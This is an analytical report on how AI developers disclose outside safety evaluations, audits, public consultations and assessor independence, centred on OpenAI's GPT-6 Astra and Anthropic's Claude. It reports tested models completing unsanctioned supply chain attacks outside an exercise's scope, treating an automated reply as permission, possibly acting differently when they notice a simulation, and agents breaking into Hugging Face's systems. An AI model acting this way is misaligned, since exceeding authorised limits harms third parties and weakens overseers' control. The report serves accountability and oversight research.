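| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work, without the usual rules on asking for confirmation | OpenAI | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Completed a supply chain attack outside the scope of the exercise | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

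Both sets of results could be right. OpenAI planted two specific temptations in a hacking exercise, while AISI gave the models a simulated internet with software projects to interfere with. A model could leave the planted services alone and still overstep elsewhere. OpenAI likewise warns in the card that a rate of zero on its test does not show that Astra would respect every boundary. Differences in skill may also explain part of the gap AISI found, because the percentages count completed attacks and a weaker model might try one and fail. But AISI also reported that Astra engaged in unsanctioned activity more often than the older models.

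Readers who stop after OpenAI's seven points won't learn about AISI's result. Those points do include unwelcome news, such as a decline in how easily OpenAI can monitor Astra's reasoning, and OpenAI describes independent tests elsewhere in the card. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the security company Socket, mentions passages on simulated supply chain attacks and fake identities, which match AISI's work. Socket objects that OpenAI left these findings out of its launch announcement, where it contrasted Sol's 48% rate of going beyond an authorized target with 0% for Astra.

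Each publisher provided information that the other could not. AISI gave its own judgement, as the tester, of what the result means. It thought it "possible the model could attempt this unsanctioned behaviour" outside a simulation, and said the main limitation was that Astra might have noticed signs of the simulation and behaved differently. AISI also reported that Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The older models never asked for permission. When AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the exercise to listed local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

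OpenAI provides data that only the company holds. It replayed more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of its coding tool and found that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. It also described the safeguards on the public version, such as monitoring for misaligned actions whenever Astra uses tools. AISI could not have reported how a model behaves when used inside OpenAI, but OpenAI's account of AISI's work is not independent.

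Help Net Security does not give the number of runs. If AISI ran each model equally often, the smallest number of runs per model that fits both percentages is 48, with 14 completed attacks for Astra and 3 for Sol. With 48 independent runs per model, the 95% ranges would be roughly 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol. The difference would then probably be real, but "nearly five times as often" would be too precise.

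A later AISI test shows the kind of detail that makes an evaluation easier to interpret. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it finished, and AISI explained that an unrelated fault had cut the twelfth short. AISI also disclosed that it had mistakenly started both models further inside the network than it intended. Twelve successes in 12 runs put the success rate under those conditions above about 78%, by the same arithmetic that gives an upper limit when testers find no failures. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* notes that AISI described the results as the models' minimum capabilities and said the limit was probably higher.

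### What naming an assessor reveals

Naming an assessor can make a disclosure more informative, as OpenAI's references to the security testing firm Irregular show. In 2025, OpenAI listed Irregular's assessment of GPT-5 among the outside reports it had checked for accuracy and confidentiality before publication. In August 2026, Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* that OpenAI had named Irregular again when it disclosed an incident during outside testing. OpenAI called the firm its third-party safety partner and said Irregular had uncovered the incident.

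Irregular has also published its own results for Astra, in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The firm names the three sets of tests it used and reports that Astra solved more of the easy, medium and hard challenges than the comparison model, though neither solved any "elite" ones. Irregular also thanks OpenAI for its commitment to testing and security.

Readers can connect these documents because OpenAI named Irregular instead of writing "an external partner" each time. Irregular has tested several OpenAI models and is on friendly terms with the company. At least one of its tests went beyond the intended limits, and Irregular reported the problem, which counts in its favor. Readers can't learn from the name how long the firm had for testing, what it was paid or what its contract allows it to publish.

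Naming the evaluator also lets readers compare its account with the developer's. OpenAI disclosed that AISI had identified 19 events in which models acted outside the authorized boundary during a test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI attributed the rest to "models from another lab". Because OpenAI named AISI, readers could look up AISI's account and find that the other 17 involved Anthropic's Mythos 5.

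If several developers rely on the same few firms, one firm's faulty set-up could affect them all. Help Net Security describes an Anthropic incident that followed a mistake in a third-party testing environment, and CyberScoop reports that OpenAI responded to its own incidents by promising to review its procedures for third-party testing. Help Net Security doesn't say who ran the environment, so its account alone doesn't show whether the two companies had separate problems or a shared one.

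### Audits and the four Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party work that requires deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditor verifies a developer's claims about safety and security, and judges its systems and practices against standards such as the company's own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. A company could pass the first test and fail the second, for example by accurately disclosing that its security is weak.

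They want audits to cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally. The audits would address risks ranging from misuse and unintended behavior to theft of the model and social harms such as addiction. They also warn against "abstraction errors", which means drawing conclusions about the whole from a test of one part. For example, a model that passes every evaluation of its behavior could still be stolen from a badly protected server.

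Audits can't all provide the same confidence, so the paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels.

- **Level 1:** Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and speak mainly to the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally.
- **Level 2:** Auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and take a broader view of risks across the company. The paper recommends this as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the company for weeks or months, is one possible way to get the access.
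- **Level 3:** Auditors take still less for granted and examine the relevant systems, processes and risks more fully. This is not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally.
- **Level 4:** Auditors can rule out deception by the company that would materially change their findings. This is not yet feasible either.

So even the best current assessments cannot rule out that a developer misled its assessors about something important. Nothing in METR's reviews suggests that Anthropic did this, but METR could catch a false statement only if its questions or its own tests happened to expose it.

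Most third-party assessments don't reach even level 1, because the assessors work only from public information and publicly available products. Brundage and colleagues point out that readers often can't learn the exact conditions of a test or whether somebody softened or withheld a bad result. When developers do grant deeper access, it is usually under one-off contracts that the public can't see. These hidden contracts, missing methods and unnamed assessors make it hard to tell from a system card what level of assurance an outside assessment provided.

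Brundage and colleagues argue that asking developers to publish everything would not enable the public to judge them. Many important details are legitimately confidential, since a full description of a company's security would help people break in. Even if companies published these details, most readers would need an expert to interpret them. Readers also have good reason to doubt companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. An independent party therefore has to see the private material and publish a conclusion that others can rely on, as financial auditors do.

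METR's review supports only part of this argument. The redacted passages hardly affected its conclusions, so confidentiality was not the main obstacle to understanding the report. The answers to METR's questions made more difference, leading it to drop or downgrade several objections. Anthropic then added some of that information to its revised report, so it could have published it from the start. However, it took experts to work out which questions to ask. Developers could probably publish much more than they do, but outsiders would still need someone to ask about what was missing.

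**Cost and capacity.** Audits would be expensive, especially if auditors had to repeat large experiments. If the company pays, the auditor has a reason to keep it happy. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and want rules to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on other ways to fund audits. There may not be enough auditors either. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and Brundage and colleagues list rapid growth without a loss of quality among the most urgent challenges. If companies were legally required to hire auditors, demand would grow much faster than new auditors could be trained. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation and joint teams drawn from several organisations, which could help, but neither would produce many new experts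 quickly.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditing could become a checkbox exercise or fall behind the technology. They suggest an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees company auditors in the United States. They also want auditors to be able to set their own measures and criteria, rather than only validate the company's chosen approach. This is in tension with their wish for a standardised process and report. Companies will find it harder to game an audit if they can't predict what each auditor will check, but readers will then find it harder to compare results across companies.

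Audit findings can also become outdated, because a company can change its model, the surrounding software or its safeguards within days of an audit. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and treat the finding as void once those conditions change. A developer that quotes an audit in a system card would then have to say which version the auditor examined and whether the finding still applies.

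## Consultation with experts, affected groups and the public

Developers can ignore the outsiders they consult, so readers can judge how much a consultation mattered only if they can trace the advice to a decision.

### Input and influence

Experts who judge a model's answers rate them, write better ones or criticize the developer's idea of a good answer. They influence the developer if it changes its definitions, training or release plans because of what they said. Experts who approve a plan the developer already had may do useful work without influencing the developer.

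People a model is likely to affect can describe harms and needs that the developer doesn't know about. A blind user might explain that the model's descriptions of a street don't help her cross it. Her account is input, and it influences development when the developer adds a test for such descriptions or a rule about them.

When a company surveys the public about what a model should do, it collects people's preferences and, ideally, their reasons. If most respondents prefer the company's existing rules, the company may feel reassured, but the survey has not influenced those rules.

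The number of experts a company consulted doesn't show how much they contributed or whether the company acted on their advice. "We consulted 170 experts" could mean that each spent a week correcting answers or that all of them joined one video call. Companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to explain how outsiders are involved could arguably keep that promise by giving a headcount, and OpenAI's answer to the Hiroshima questionnaire relied on several.

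An informative disclosure would answer five questions:

1. Whom did the developer ask?
2. How did it choose them?
3. What did they say?
4. What did the developer change as a result?
5. What did it reject, and why?

Developers have the least incentive to answer the last question, but the answer is often the most revealing, because a company that lists only the advice it took may have picked the advice that suited its plans.

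### Expert probing

In expert probing, specialists use a model on tasks from their own field and then answer a structured survey about it. OpenAI uses probing to learn how much help the model could give someone, and says that fixed tests may not capture experts' judgement or the context of real work. In red-teaming, outsiders also put difficult requests to an unreleased model, but they are trying to break particular safeguards.

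In OpenAI's biology exercises, the specialists planned end-to-end scenarios. They compared how much the model would help an expert like themselves with how much it would help a novice, and reported where it gave useful help with a step and where it only summarised. Such detail is hard to get from a multiple-choice test. However, a virologist has to guess what a beginner would find difficult. She may overrate the model's instructions because she fills in gaps from experience without noticing. Her scores are informed opinions that only a study with novices could check.

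OpenAI says the exercises were part of its overall assessment before it released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and that it shared them in both system cards. In its general account of the method, OpenAI doesn't say how many specialists took part, how it found them or whether their scores changed a decision.

### The clinicians and ChatGPT

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the fullest account of the outside advice it took. OpenAI has a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries, and more than 170 of them contributed. Each did at least one of four jobs: writing ideal answers, analysing the model's answers, rating answers from different models for safety, or giving general advice. OpenAI does not say how many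 did each job, so it is unclear how many of the 170 judged the new model.

Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers in difficult conversations and compared the new model with older ones. OpenAI also scored the model automatically on separate sets of more than 1,000 conversations per topic.

| Topic | Clinicians' sample | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, according to clinicians | Automated score, previous GPT-5 to new GPT-5 |
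|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 677 | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 507 | 42% | 50% to 97% |

OpenAI says in its opening sentence that it worked with more than 170 experts and reduced responses that fall short of its desired behavior by 65% to 80%. The reduction is OpenAI's own estimate, based on its own definitions of a good answer, though a hurried reader could think the experts measured it. It compares the new model with the August version of GPT-5. The clinicians found a smaller drop, of 39% to 52%, compared with GPT-4o, an older model. The figures can all be correct because the baselines and conversations differ.

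Even those figures are hard to interpret without the underlying rates. If GPT-4o gave undesired answers in 60% of these conversations, a 39% reduction would mean the new model still gave them in about 37%. If GPT-4o did so in 20%, the new model's rate would be about 12%. Neither rate would describe ordinary use, because the conversations were deliberately hard, but a reader would view the new model very differently at 37% than at 12%.

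OpenAI did report that the clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which it called "fair" reliability. Raters sometimes agree by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this: κ = (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two clinicians agree on 74% of answers. If each marks half of all answers as undesired, c is 0.50 and κ is 0.48, which is moderate. If each marks only a fifth, c rises to 0.68 and κ falls to 0.19, which is poor. Readers again need the share of answers that clinicians marked as undesired to know which value is closer to the truth.

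OpenAI didn't name the clinicians in this account or explain how it chose them, whether it paid them or whether they knew which model had written an answer. It also didn't publish its "taxonomies", the detailed guides that define good and bad answers. It says outside experts review its definitions and policies, and that clinicians "validated our areas of focus", but gives no example of advice it rejected. It mentions user research but doesn't describe consulting people who had been through a crisis while using ChatGPT, or their families.

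OpenAI's safety report, *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), discloses even less. It repeats the number of experts and the 65% to 80% figure, but the only results it gives are from automated tests. The clinicians' ratings and their level of agreement are in the blog post.

### Two thousand people and two sets of rules

In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 US adults to help write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a chatbot. During training, a model judges which of two answers better fits a principle. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* is the main account of the exercise.

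A survey company recruited people to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography. Anthropic had considered recruiting through groups such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning, but decided a representative sample was a manageable first step. It then admitted only people who said they had recently read about and discussed generative AI, because participants in unscreened trials had submitted confused statements. The sample therefore represented, at best, Americans already paying attention to AI.

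Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were, among other things, hateful, irrelevant, duplicated or technically infeasible, leaving 275. Even if every vote had gone to those 275, each would have received about 139 on average. With a perfectly random sample, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points for 139 votes, compared with 3 points for 1,000 votes. The number of participants therefore makes support for any single statement look more precisely measured than it was.

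The organisers then merged similar statements and turned them into principles that began "Choose the response that". *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) credits four people with this stage, two from each organisation. Anthropic acknowledged that the work was subjective and explained its choices. For instance, it was unsure whether removing duplicates had been right, since keeping them might have better preserved majority opinion.

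It also published examples of statements it left out. "AI should have emotion" had too little support. Two others, one putting the common good ahead of individual rights and one putting individual liberty first, failed because the two main groups of voters disagreed about them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. Requiring both groups to agree weakens that objection, because the larger group could not simply outvote the smaller one. But this requirement also removed the questions on which people most needed a way to settle their differences.

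About half of the concepts and values in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) overlapped with those in the company's own constitution. Anthropic trained one small research model on each constitution. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories tested and did equally well on language and mathematics. However, Anthropic used the same training prompts for both models, which it thought was probably a mistake because some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts. *C3AI* (2025) points out that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle in its constitution, so readers can tell much less about the public's influence on the model than about its influence on the text.

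Claude, Anthropic's actual product, kept a constitution that employees had put together, but the exercise later led to one change. For the Claude 3 models, announced in March 2024, the company added a principle encouraging respect for disability rights and credited this research (Anthropic, 2024).

OpenAI consulted the public on its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave. It described pilot studies in February 2025 and reported the results of a larger effort that August in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part in the larger effort. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

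Anthropic's participants had proposed rules, while OpenAI's ranked possible answers to requests and did not have to read the company's rules, the Model Spec. Each participant looked at between 5 and 20 requests that OpenAI had selected, ranked four answers to each and explained the ranking. A model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and its rankings matched people's about 80% of the time. The differences were mostly in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

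The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support for the Model Spec than it may seem. OpenAI warns that the rules leave room for interpretation and that the model doing the ranking had already been trained on human preference data. Its rankings might therefore have matched people's preferences partly because of that training, and a different model could have produced a different percentage.

OpenAI looked for possible changes in two ways. In one, it used a model to analyze the disagreements, propose new wording and test whether that wording brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and made proposals, and a model was used to check those proposals against participants' explanations. Staff then reviewed the proposals. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant.

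*OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), from the news site LLMBase, lists the outcomes of the consultation. OpenAI clarified that its models may produce political content written for a broad or unspecified audience. Participants also supported more political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. They supported erotica for consenting adults as well, which OpenAI postponed pending more research and product work.

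OpenAI's reason for rejecting tailored political content is fair, since someone ranking four answers to one request isn't thinking about what happens when a campaign sends a million such requests. But the company made the change that clarified its rules and declined or postponed the two that would have loosened them. In its account of the exercise, it also said that it was less likely to adopt changes to its highest-level rules. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that many changes since the first version have come from public feedback. Its own staff approve the final text.

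### Newer exercises

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) includes much more of what OpenAI's participants said. The researchers asked people to rate criteria for a good answer and add their own. After cleaning, the dataset contained about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. On average, roughly 17 people responded to each request, again far fewer than the headline figure of a thousand.

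The full dataset preserves disagreements that a summary can hide. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one positively rated criterion was to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include the relevant Islamic context. A shorter version of the dataset, with about four compatible criteria per request, omitted both. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects participants' dominant views.

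The researchers tested the criteria with 982 people, 297 of whom were new to the project. When one answer met the criteria better than another, participants preferred it a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers describe the criteria as the participants' views, not OpenAI's, and report no resulting change to the Model Spec. The dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, which Meta hosts, similarly has no stated connection to any rule. It contains 233,319 comparisons from people in five countries.

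Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in the same month, a long explanation of the character and values it wants the model to have. Anthropic says it sought feedback from "various external experts" and from earlier versions of Claude. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) adds that the outside experts worked in areas where AI models pose higher risks. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) list "several Claude models" among the authors and thank "external reviewers" without naming them. These accounts don't report what any reviewer said or which passages changed.

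Anthropic also said it hoped an outside community would emerge to criticize such documents. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues offered such criticism in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, recommending that Anthropic tie its undefined ethical terms to human rights law. Their advice is public, so anyone will be able to compare it with any response from Anthropic.

Anthropic has since held conversations with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* says only that the company hopes these "might inform" its work, including the constitution. It reports no change to Claude's rules, but it describes one experiment that came out of the conversations. Scholars of character formation had talked about how a mentor can act as an outside conscience, so Anthropic gave Claude a tool that returned a short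 reminder of its ethical commitments. With the tool, Claude misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests, although Anthropic doesn't yet know how much of the effect came from the reminder and how much from pausing.

### The test applied

The answers below come from the published accounts of each exercise.

| Exercise | Whom did the developer ask? | How did it choose them? | What did they say? | What changed? | What did it reject, and why? |
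|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology probing | Specialists, without a number in the general account | Not stated | Scores and comments, which OpenAI says it shared in system cards | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI's clinician study | More than 170 clinicians, by profession | Not stated | Summary ratings and level of agreement | A new version of the model, with no change traced to specific advice | Not stated |
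| Anthropic's public constitution | About 1,000 US adults, with demographics | Survey company, population targets and screening questions | Statements and votes, published | A research model, then one principle for Claude | Examples, with reasons |
| OpenAI's Model Spec exercise | About 1,000 people in 19 countries, with demographics | Partly stated, including the English requirement | Rankings, reasons and criteria, published | A clarification on political content | Two proposals, with reasons |
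| Claude's 2026 constitution | "Various external experts" | By risk area, according to Axios | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic's dialogues | More than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups | For their traditions of thought about character | One theme from one session | One experiment | Not stated |

The best-documented exercises may have had the least effect on products. Anthropic documented the 2023 exercise in detail, including its abandoned prototype, but that exercise mainly shaped a research model. Clinicians wrote ideal answers for a model that OpenAI then put into ChatGPT, but readers know little about their advice. This doesn't prove that the companies are hiding anything, because anonymous votes are easier to publish than experts' comments on a product.

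Almost none of the people consulted were chosen because a model is likely to affect them. The religious groups come closest, but Anthropic approached them for their thinking about good character, which makes them more like experts. A developer could also consult ten friends and still answer all five of the test's questions honestly. The answers would show that the consultation was weak but wouldn't improve it.

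### Decoration and confidentiality

A sceptic could say that consultation is mostly for show, because the developer chooses the participants, writes the questions and interprets the answers, then benefits from the participants' credibility. OpenAI itself worries that a process with many automated steps may not provide enough legitimacy. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi complains that Anthropic doesn't address who is in charge of changing the document or who has to approve the changes. Without that information, outside reviewers can't know whom they have to persuade.

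The criticism is hard to dismiss when OpenAI mentions 170 experts alongside an improvement that the experts did not measure. It is less convincing for the Model Spec exercise, because OpenAI disclosed that people had wanted things it refused to give them, and a survey done only for show would have made the company look better.

Developers can reply that advisers need confidentiality to speak freely. A psychiatrist might call a product dangerous in private but choose milder words if her name would appear beside them. A member of the clergy might not want his congregation to know that he advises an AI company. These are good reasons to withhold names, and sometimes comments. The non-disclosure agreements that OpenAI describes for its third-party assessors let it share confidential information with them, and protect that information more than the assessors' ability to speak freely.

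A developer can explain its own decisions under either kind of confidentiality, as OpenAI did after the review of gpt-oss. On a panel of five, readers might work out who made even an unattributed objection, so the members could approve the wording before publication. With 170 clinicians, OpenAI could write "several clinicians advised us to end such conversations sooner, and we decided against it because users might not seek help elsewhere" (an invented example) without identifying anyone.

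## Who decides what outside assessors may publish

Unlike the people a developer consults, assessors usually write their own reports. The developer often has some control over what those reports contain, and its contract with the assessor determines how much.

### Six parts of independence

An assessor's independence depends on who selects it, who pays it, who sets the scope, who grants access, who edits the report and who can end the work. A developer that controls any of these can change what the public reads, even if everything published is true.

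Suppose a developer invites outsiders to examine the monitoring system that should catch its AI agents breaking rules. It can choose between two honest firms, one specialising in reviewing documents and the other in defeating monitors. The document reviewers would probably describe a well-designed system, because nobody on their team knows how to break one. The developer could get much the same result by hiring the other firm but refusing to let its best attacker take part.

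Payment affects an assessor's judgement calls, including how to word a finding. If a monitor misses 6% of serious violations, the assessor can write that it misses "a small minority" or "about one in seventeen". An assessor hoping for another contract may prefer the milder wording without realising why.

The scope of an assessment determines which of several possible true results there is to publish. If a developer asks an assessor whether a monitor catches known attacks, the assessor might report that it caught 97 out of 100. If the developer asks what the monitor misses, the same assessor might invent 100 new attacks and find that it catches 60. Limited access has a similar effect, because an assessor who sees only the agents that customers use can't report on the ones that work inside the company.

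A developer that edits the assessor's report can remove the list of violations that a monitor missed as confidential and keep the sentence saying that the monitor caught most of them. If the developer can end the work early, it can do so before the assessor runs the test that would confirm a suspected gap, and a careful assessor might then leave the suspicion out of the report.

Developers can give up some kinds of control over an outside assessment and keep others. For example, OpenAI did not pay for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. Legal review is easy to justify because METR had seen sensitive information. The communications role is harder to explain as protecting secrets, since a communications team normally looks after a company's reputation.

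### Who funds the assessors

Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given METR access and tokens, the units used to measure model use, but no payment, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR's money comes from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*. METR therefore doesn't need fees from developers, but it still depends on them for access to unreleased models.

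Other assessors have closer commercial ties. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, is one of the companies OpenAI chose for its new programme of outside assessments. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post by Mowshowitz (2026), cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but readers of its findings should know about the offer.

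Anthropic is working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least a billion dollars to developing new safeguards. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic wants its evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Faculty would be judging the safety of a company with which its owner has a very large deal, even if Accenture is too big to depend on one partner.

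Some critics compare private AI auditors with accountants who audit their own clients, and argue that only government regulation would solve the problem. A regulator could take over selecting and paying assessors, but it would still have to decide what they may publish, and much of the current argument is about that decision.

### OpenAI's four agreements

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 12 September, after Anthropic promised to bring in outside evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. He promised the evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

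On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements for embedded assessments by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI said it would give them some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list, which includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). OpenAI also linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

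Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in detail, and Mowshowitz quotes Apollo Research's terms and parts of OpenAI's announcement. The table combines these accounts with press coverage. A dash means none of these sources gives the term, though the contract may cover it.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI and whether safeguards would notice | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; also its monitoring | Quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behavior | What happens inside models during training |
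| Duration | Four months | – | Six weeks from early December | – |
| Payment | – | None, under its general policy | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | – |
| OpenAI approves the assessor's staff | – | – | Yes | – |
| Talks with employees | Pre-approved employees; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others who approach it | – | Pre-approved researchers | – |
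| Publishing what employees say | Only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | – | – | – |
| What OpenAI can redact | Confidential information, including evidence | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
| Unreleased models | Access to some | Access to checkpoints from the chosen run | Access to at least one, but no published results about it | Access to internal models |
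| Disputes | – | – | OpenAI's executives, then a board committee | – |

OpenAI chose the reinforcement learning run, in which a model is rewarded for successful attempts, that METR will examine. METR can set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access, including looking for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. If a smaller run produced worse behavior, METR would have no reason to come across it.

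Transluce's terms on unreleased models are more restrictive. Suppose it found that OpenAI's tests caught nine in ten deceptive answers from a released model but only three in ten from an internal one. It could publish only the first figure. Transluce can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, but readers might not be able to tell how. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a group with some authority over the company would see both figures.

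Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. This term is useful because OpenAI will know that any refusal will be public. Transluce will also document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

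The pilot's published terms don't include a cooling-off period to stop its staff from moving straight to a rival. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that developers worry embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to competitors. The terms also don't specify who could end the pilot early.

Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, but it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The arrangement also resembles what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation. Such work can make models safer, but it gives the public little independent information if Goodfire's important findings stay inside OpenAI.

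### What employees can tell an assessor

Assessors who can talk to a company's staff can learn what its documents leave out. In an NPR story that Boise State Public Radio republished, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that employees help assessors find their blind spots. By her reading, only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to staff.

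Apollo can talk to OpenAI employees, but it can publish information based on those conversations only if OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records. Without those records, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said. If OpenAI declined to give an attestation, Apollo could disclose this and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions.

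This rule sensibly stops an assessor from presenting one employee's recollection, which may be wrong, as a fact about the company. But it also lets OpenAI keep a true statement out of Apollo's report by not confirming it, and readers would then learn only that something was missing. A fairer rule would let the assessor publish the claim as unconfirmed, alongside OpenAI's response, unless its content was confidential.

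Contact with assessors was already a sensitive subject at OpenAI. Around the start of October, it fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) covers both sides of the dispute.

Korbak had been the technical contact for the staff of METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believed OpenAI had really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

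Balesni wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang wrote that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had all violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that the violations were repeated and went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company had parted ways with them for allegedly sharing confidential information with a third-party safety organisation. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces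 a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders denied that the decisions were about raising safety concerns. They said the company's investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three described in their open letter.

OpenAI does not specify in its statement what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. METR declined to comment. Either way, employees now have a reason to be careful with assessors, and the three warned that former colleagues already were. A list of approved contacts might reassure the people on it that they have permission to talk, but it would not have settled Korbak's case. He was an official contact, and by his account the objection was to how he communicated. Employees in that position also need written rules about what they can share.

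Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a reason to work less with METR. OpenAI included METR in its November agreements, so it did not end the relationship.

### Employee-like access, promised and delivered

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access." This is strong evidence that OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise, because Transluce negotiated the terms and has no obvious reason to understate its access. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurances, emphasised that the assessors have deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Both can be true, because an outsider could have access to a very sensitive model without being free to choose what to examine next.

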